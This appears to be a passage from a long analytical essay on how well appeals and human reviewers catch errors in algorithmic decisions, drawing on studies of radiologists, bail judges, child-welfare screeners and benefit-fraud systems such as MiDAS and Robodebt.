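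Another fault was discovered only because the inspectors requested the file. An insurer's system had chosen the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer paid the $108 claim and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 more. It was also working on an automated process to prevent the fault from happening again, but that process would not by itself pay the earlier claims.

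Grouping appeals by type of case can show where to look for problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it reviewed overturned 95% of appealed denials. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. The insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. These figures give a regulator good reason to examine how naviHealth makes its initial decisions, though they do not identify the fault.

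Some systematic errors never lead to an appeal. People do not usually complain about a payment they should not have received, and job applicants cannot see that a tool rejects everyone of their age. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), which Stewart discusses, the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared results across applicants and showed that the company's hiring algorithm filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000.

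### Who has to do the work

Appeals leave part of the oversight to people who did not choose the system and may be least able to challenge it. They have to understand a letter, meet a deadline and collect documents, often while they are ill or short of money. In the extreme case of Robodebt, people had to document earnings from years before, and most of those contacted in its pilots never responded.

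Changing the system can help people without requiring them to appeal. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, where an algorithm estimates the value of homes for property tax. The county had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In Chicago, a new model introduced in 2021 removed about half of this disparity. The improvement was almost the same whether measured before or after appeals, so appeals had little effect on it.

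Errors that affect many people get little attention in the common view of appeals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions on a discussion paper about AI and found that they mainly described contestability as a way to protect individuals. Most called for the same appeal processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. Lazcoz and de Hert doubt that giving individuals a legal right to request human intervention achieves much. They would rather require organisations to show that human intervention works.

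When an appeal exposes a fault, the organisation can search its records for other cases the fault affected and correct them without waiting for those people to appeal. If appeal and success rates matched those in Medicare Advantage, individual appeals would correct about 93 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals in the benefits example, while a search that found nine-tenths of the affected cases would correct 900.

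Reopening past decisions that share an error works best when the cause is easy to find in the records, such as a wrong tax number. It does little for isolated errors, and a fault in judging someone's illness may require a new assessment of each person. Reopening can also do harm. Robodebt was a mass re-examination of old payments, based on evidence that could not show whether people owed anything. An agency could reasonably correct underpayments automatically but require individual proof before it demands money back.

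Collective complaints let people share the work and compare their cases. A union or an advice centre that sees 30 similar refusals can spot a pattern that a single client would miss, and one expert can examine the system for all the clients. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could test high-risk systems on behalf of those affected. But representatives need access and influence, which Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked when it opposed the welfare model.

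Public bodies can also act without a complaint. The inspector general recommends that Medicare's regulator regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, and fix the faults in initial reviews that lead to so many reversals. The regulator could also have independent doctors check a random sample of unappealed denials every year, which would provide an estimate of u without requiring patients to do anything.

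## Experiments on people who review an algorithm's recommendation

A reviewer at the final-decision stage can prevent harm, whereas an appeal can correct a decision only after it has taken effect. But the reviewer has to recognise the error without a complaint that points to it. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them cases with known answers, along with an algorithm's recommendations, and making sure that some of the recommendations are wrong.

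### From judgment to override

To correct an error, a reviewer has to form a judgment of the case, notice that it conflicts with the system's output, decide that their own judgment is right, and change the outcome. If the reviewer's judgment is wrong, the same steps will replace a correct output with a wrong one. The table gives invented figures for one reviewer. Each percentage applies to the cases that passed the step above it.

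| Step | When the system is wrong | When the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Forms a judgment that contradicts the output | 80% (correctly) | 10% (wrongly) |
| Notices the conflict | 90% | 90% |
| Trusts their own judgment over the output | 70% | 30% |
| Changes the outcome | 95% | 95% |
| Completes all four steps | 48% (catch rate) | 2.6% (wrong-override rate) |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. If this reviewer followed their own judgment whenever they disagreed with the system, they would catch 68% of the errors but wrongly change 8.6% of the correct outputs. If a tedious form discouraged half of all changes, both rates would halve. To catch more errors without wrongly changing more correct outputs, the reviewer has to judge cases better or get better at telling when the system is right.

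Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a recommendation even after noticing that it conflicts with their own judgment. But a recommendation can also shape the reviewer's judgment from the start, so that they see no conflict and approve an error in good faith.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

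| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Both combined, for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced group did slightly better. Experience mainly raised the catch rate, from 20% to 46%, while the wrong-override rate stayed between 18% and 20%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed by suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

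The experiment compared the effects of correct and incorrect suggestions. It did not compare reading with and without AI, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI was simulated, so the results concern how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI rather than to a real product.

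In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published a test of a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and gives each a score. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted the mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) unaided but only 39% (five or six) with the AI. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely when using the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

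The AI's false alarms did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. Perhaps they took a low score as a sign that a suspicious-looking area was harmless. On one healthy mammogram, where the highest of the three scores was 35%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did so with it.

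An algorithm's false alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

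### Adjustments that made predictions worse

People can also do harm by intervening. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles and chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

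Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often. The second group changed the estimate in 63% of cases. Their predictions missed the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for unadjusted estimates, a small but statistically significant loss of accuracy.

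The participants also didn't focus their adjustments on the worst errors. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the others. When they adjusted the bad estimates, they changed them by an average of 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion is fair for this task, but participants had little chance of succeeding at it. They had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model and received no feedback. The model's largest errors presumably concerned pupils who did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing in the profile would have shown which pupils these were. A welfare official who can telephone a claimant is in a better position because they can get information the model didn't have.

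Some people reject algorithms even when this makes their forecasts less accurate. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even ones with up to twice the algorithm's error rate. The Zurich participants showed no such aversion, perhaps partly because they knew the model was imperfect but never saw which of its estimates were wrong.

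### Can a reviewer prevent discrimination?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 other people who had first added up numbers and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

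One group decided alone. Another received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

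Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following it. Yet the AI still reversed the direction of gender discrimination, because a slight influence in the same direction across thousands of choices produces a systematic error.

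The set-up gave the professionals a reason to discriminate, since they earned more by picking the applicants the AI predicted would perform well. This incentive is fairly realistic, as 13 of them said in follow-up interviews that they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Reviewers may also add to a system's bias. Barot describes a laboratory version of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Participants who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm alone and amplified its bias. They could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

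### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

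The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the studies used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
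| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI. As AI systems improve, more tasks will resemble spotting fake hotel reviews, unless the people checking the AI's recommendations have information that it lacks.

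*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. It covers 420 papers up to October 2026, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone.

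In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. A later trial of patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

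In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses improved the results of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

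### Supplying information or choosing the action

Research on automation in aviation, process control and similar fields suggests that people lose much of their ability to step in when the computer selects the action instead of only gathering and analysing information. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in 2014. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a system by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this ranking matched people's performance. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to 1 (more automation always goes with better performance).

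People performed better with more automation while it worked (0.51). When it broke down and they had to take over, those who had relied on more automation did worse (−0.34) and tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29). In the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing the action, the contrast was sharper, at 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six, so it is weak evidence for the plausible idea that people who still choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation and are therefore better prepared to manage alone.

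Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The type of failure also differs, because an operator whose automation has broken down knows that something is wrong, whereas a wrong recommendation on a benefit claim looks like any other recommendation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers some evidence that AI recommendations make people readier to give a positive answer. Participants kept to a cautious standard of evidence when they had no recommendations, but lowered it when they did. Experts were better than novices at telling the cases apart, but their standard shifted just as much. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy can miss this change, because a gain in one kind of case can hide a loss in another.

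It may therefore be better to show a reviewer the relevant facts than a proposed decision. The Department for Work and Pensions does something close to this when it refers requests for advances to officials without showing them a score or recommending a refusal. But officials then lose whatever help a good recommendation would have given them.

### The effect of rare errors

The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. If the system had erred in 1% of cases, they would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to see that many. Experiments therefore use much higher error rates than most organisations would tolerate, and often a higher prevalence of the condition than reviewers would see in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without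 cancer, whereas in ordinary screening only a small minority have it.

The difference matters because a sensible reviewer demands more evidence when errors are rare. Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. For correct outputs these impressions follow a normal distribution around 0, and for wrong ones they follow the same distribution around 2, measured in standard deviations. To leave as few errors as possible, the reviewer should override when the impression exceeds:

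t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − e)/e)

where e is the system's error rate.

| System's error rate | Threshold t | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. When one output in 100 is wrong, even a strong suspicion is usually mistaken, so the reviewer does best to let most suspicious outputs through. Review then removes only about 5% of the errors. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the reviewer should lower the threshold for overriding, which raises the catch rate in the last row to 44%.

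Real reviewers can do worse than this if they also check less carefully, as in Dell'Acqua's model. A catch rate measured in an experiment where errors are frequent is therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve with a reliable system. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have built some trust, but a radiologist who has used a good tool for months will have seen thousands.

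### Testing the usual remedies

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that AI systems should show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how a system reasons and feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). All three ideas are reasonable, but the evidence for the first two is mixed.

#### Explanations

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change the combined performance of people and AI. The 2026 update links them to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which may help. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments also differed in other ways. People can also perform better with AI than alone without catching more of its errors. A persuasive explanation could make people follow both good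 and bad advice more often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see on the screen that the generic AI had given an applicant a better grade for being a man, but the AI still influenced them. The explanation helped them notice the problem, but did not include what their employer wanted them to do about it.

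#### Confidence scores

Confidence scores also had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In principle, reviewers can use them to decide where to look, but a high score on a wrong output may discourage them from checking it. A score on a marked area also cannot help a radiologist find a cancer that the AI has not marked.

#### Training and experience

Experience helped in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, although even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong mammogram ratings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The academy selects its cadets as well as training them, so the gap may not be due to training.

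Training can also change how much people trust a system without making them better at spotting its errors. In a psychiatric study that Barot describes, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning systems were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In the error model, this raises both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. A course made up mainly of examples of AI failures could easily have the same effect. To find out, the organisers would have to test participants on correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

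#### Judging the case first

If reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation cannot influence that judgment, and any disagreement between the two is obvious. A 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube indirectly supports this approach. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, though people had written all of it. Bad advice made their diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. Barot suggests that the advice influenced the doctors because they had not been able to form a view beforehand, rather than because they deferred to machines.

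Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation does not help a reviewer decide who is right when the two disagree. In the fake hotel review task, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. A reviewer who always kept their first answer would therefore do worse than one who always accepted the AI's. According to Barot, people tend to give less weight to advice that contradicts an opinion they already hold, so judging first may replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. Judging first suits tasks where reviewers are good judges or have information of their own. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through every case in full.

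#### Making corrections easier

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined the last step, in which the reviewer changes the outcome. Participants checked AI-suggested labels, and some had to supply the correct label whenever they rejected one. This requirement made them less likely to revise the suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment of this kind with 2,784 participants and notes that people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

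An organisation can easily reduce reviewers' incentive to agree with an algorithm by making it no more work to reject an output than to accept it. Many organisations require written reasons only for an override, but they could require a short reason for either choice. This change would probably increase wrong overrides too, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewers are good enough to improve on the system.

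### What short tasks cannot show about professional work

Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if they know the right answer to each case. This favours tasks such as recognising a bird or a confirmed cancer. When an official decides whether a family's circumstances justify an exception, there may be no single right answer, and an override that researchers would count as an error could be a legitimate use of discretion.

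Participants in an experiment also usually have only the information on the screen. A professional may be able to ask a colleague, examine the patient or request a missing document, which could raise the catch rate well above the laboratory figures. But experiments seldom reproduce a full caseload or a manager who dislikes overrides, and participants know that somebody is studying their answers. This makes it hard to say whether professionals at work would do better or worse.

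Most experiments are too short to show how reviewers change over several months. They might learn where a system is weak, or they might lose the skill of judging cases without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designs for experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. Even with repeated use, reviewers can learn from experience only if they find out how their cases ended. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had received no such feedback, and many reviewers outside experiments never receive any.

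Experiments that require an answer on every case also don't show how reviewers choose what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but an experienced reviewer without time to check everything would probably have to use something like them.

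## The final decision in courts, hospitals and public agencies

Participants in an experiment usually lose little by rejecting a recommendation. But a judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice may be held responsible if that person commits a crime, and an official with a long queue of files may have no time to look for reasons to disagree. The same person might therefore review recommendations well in one job and badly in another.

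### What a reviewer needs

To correct errors, a reviewer needs enough time for each case, information that the system lacks and the competence to interpret it. They also need the authority to change the outcome, and they should not suffer for using it.

Lack of time is often the first limit on human control. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That is enough time to compare a face with a passport photograph, but hardly enough to find out why a computer has flagged someone.

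Penalties for disagreeing with an algorithm are harder to see, because they may exist only in the reviewer's mind. Albright, an economist, studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges feel safer releasing someone when they can point to a recommendation if something goes wrong.

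Public pressure can instead make judges more likely to follow an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra caution hardly changed how many defendants missed court or committed new crimes.

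Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for a process in which a person does little more than rubber-stamp a computer's decisions. One example is Facebook's outsourced content moderators, who had a few seconds to judge each post, earned little and often lacked relevant qualifications.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: the reviewer's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, authority and access to information, and how far the reviewer has to adapt to the system. Support includes psychological help for people who look at disturbing material all day. Because the criteria are matters of degree, they can show that one job is closer to rubber-stamping than another, but not how many seconds a reviewer needs for each decision.

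### Blame without control

Wagner's list includes liability because an organisation may keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Wagner's example is police officers who search air passengers selected by an algorithm. The officers formally decide whom to search, but in practice they are unlikely to ignore a lead, partly because the police use the searches to test the system. If a search is a mistake, the officer is personally liable and the software's developers are not. The claim that officers are unlikely to ignore leads rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, so it is plausible but not well established.

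The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible, but Uber had given a lone driver the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and the car's warning came too late to help much.

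Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an algorithm informs an official's decision, an investigation must cover both how the algorithm produced its output and what the official did with it. Responsibility may lie with the supplier, the public body that bought the system or the official who used it. Wagner points to aviation, where EU rules call for a "just culture". Staff face punishment for gross negligence, but not for decisions in line with their training and experience. This protection also encourages people to report faults they might otherwise hide.

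### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. It uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", though a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

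For some time after the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to read certain entries as zero, so some families received the wrong score. It would have been unethical to introduce such errors deliberately in an experiment with real children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores the workers had seen with those the tool should have shown.

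The workers compensated well for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whether the displayed score was right or far too low.

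The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Some of the families in the mislabelled reports may have needed a visit anyway, since the workers investigated about 45% of reports overall.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated from correct data. The results therefore show that workers could often make up for faulty data, but not that they predicted harm to children better than a working tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their ability to hear the caller's account and look up the correct records. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is uncertain whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

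The tool displayed only a score, not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen those data. But the workers might also have trusted the displayed data and stopped consulting the original records.

#### The effect on racial disparities

A second study examined whether the workers reduced racial disparities. The county later supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the recalculated results. For cases where workers had a choice, the table gives the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if workers had followed the tool.

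| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool was introduced. The last two rows differ partly because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races. The ratio between the groups is less sensitive to this, and it was also lower with the workers. Black children were 1.16 times as likely as white children to be investigated with the workers, and would have been 1.36 times as likely under the tool alone.

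It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy, and they note that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

An algorithm can also reduce disparities in workers' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

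### Radiologists and blood clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, which can kill if doctors miss it. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes a study at the American hospital group Northwell in which radiologists and an AI tool both assessed 32,501 scans for such clots. They disagreed on about 2%.

Chest imaging specialists then reviewed the disagreements. According to DOTmed, they sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases and with the AI in 11.3%. The radiologists had also found clots that the AI missed, which made up 15% of all confirmed cases.

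Two per cent of 32,501 scans is about 650, so the radiologists corrected roughly 580 errors and introduced about 70. An earlier conference presentation put the AI's share of correct answers at 23% of these scans, which would mean about 500 corrections and 150 new errors. The radiologists corrected far more errors than they introduced on either figure.

The share of the AI's errors that the radiologists caught is unknown, because the specialists reviewed only the cases where the radiologists disagreed with the AI. It would be half if the radiologists had also accepted 580 wrong outputs, and all if they had accepted none.

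*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of an AI tool for the same condition at another large health system, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot but in only 84% when it flagged one. Because most scans show no clot, a single override rate for all scans would hide how often radiologists rejected the flags.

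The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to question it. The study did not include an independent diagnosis for each scan that could settle this. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, which is evidence against a dramatic decline in care, but a modest number of extra mistakes could easily have occurred without noticeably changing those rates.

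Later scans also do not establish whether radiologists were right when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. Among these patients, when another scan was done within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they were probably not typical.

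### Bail judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. Risk tools estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large city who saw such a tool's recommendation and could override it.

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To deal with selective labels, they used the records of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. This was possible because cases reached judges almost at random.

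Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Almost 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they focused more on defendants' mental health, drug problems and ability to pay bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

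The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by unrelated events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer of the other defendants who came before them, while the better judges did not.

A measure of misconduct may miss good reasons for an override, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children, but the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers gave more weight to serious offences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes work by Rambachan that assumes less about what judges are trying to achieve and still finds that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is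 a minimum, so it does not contradict the higher figure.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reached a less favourable conclusion about algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed almost 1,900 hearings in which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without it. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in about half of the hearings, chosen at random.

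The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendations and in 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%.

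The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the first, the algorithm had to release as many people as the judge, so it did better if it ranked defendants by risk more accurately. The Dane County study evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, including how often it favoured cash bail. A tool could rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often. A court could correct that by changing the tool's threshold for all cases instead of relying on judges to override its recommendations case by case.

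### Benefit fraud in Michigan and the Netherlands

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed unemployment benefit fraud. The system could do so without any human involvement. According to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the alleged fraud and could take money from people's wages and tax refunds.

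An early review of 22,427 of the cases the computer had decided found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, involved no fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The Maryland document gives a later figure of 85% for 40,195 cases decided by the algorithm alone.

The state also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Accusations were therefore false much less often when staff were involved, but still almost half the time.

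The fall from 85% to 47.5% does not measure the share of false accusations that staff caught. Suppose staff received 1,000 accusations, 850 of them false, and kept all 150 true ones. To reduce the false share to 47.5%, they would have had to dismiss about 714 of the false accusations, or 84%. If the computer is wrong often enough, even good reviewers will let through many false accusations. Staff may also have handled different kinds of cases from the start, in which case the difference between the two percentages is weak evidence of what they corrected.

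In 72% of the reversed cases that had involved staff, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.

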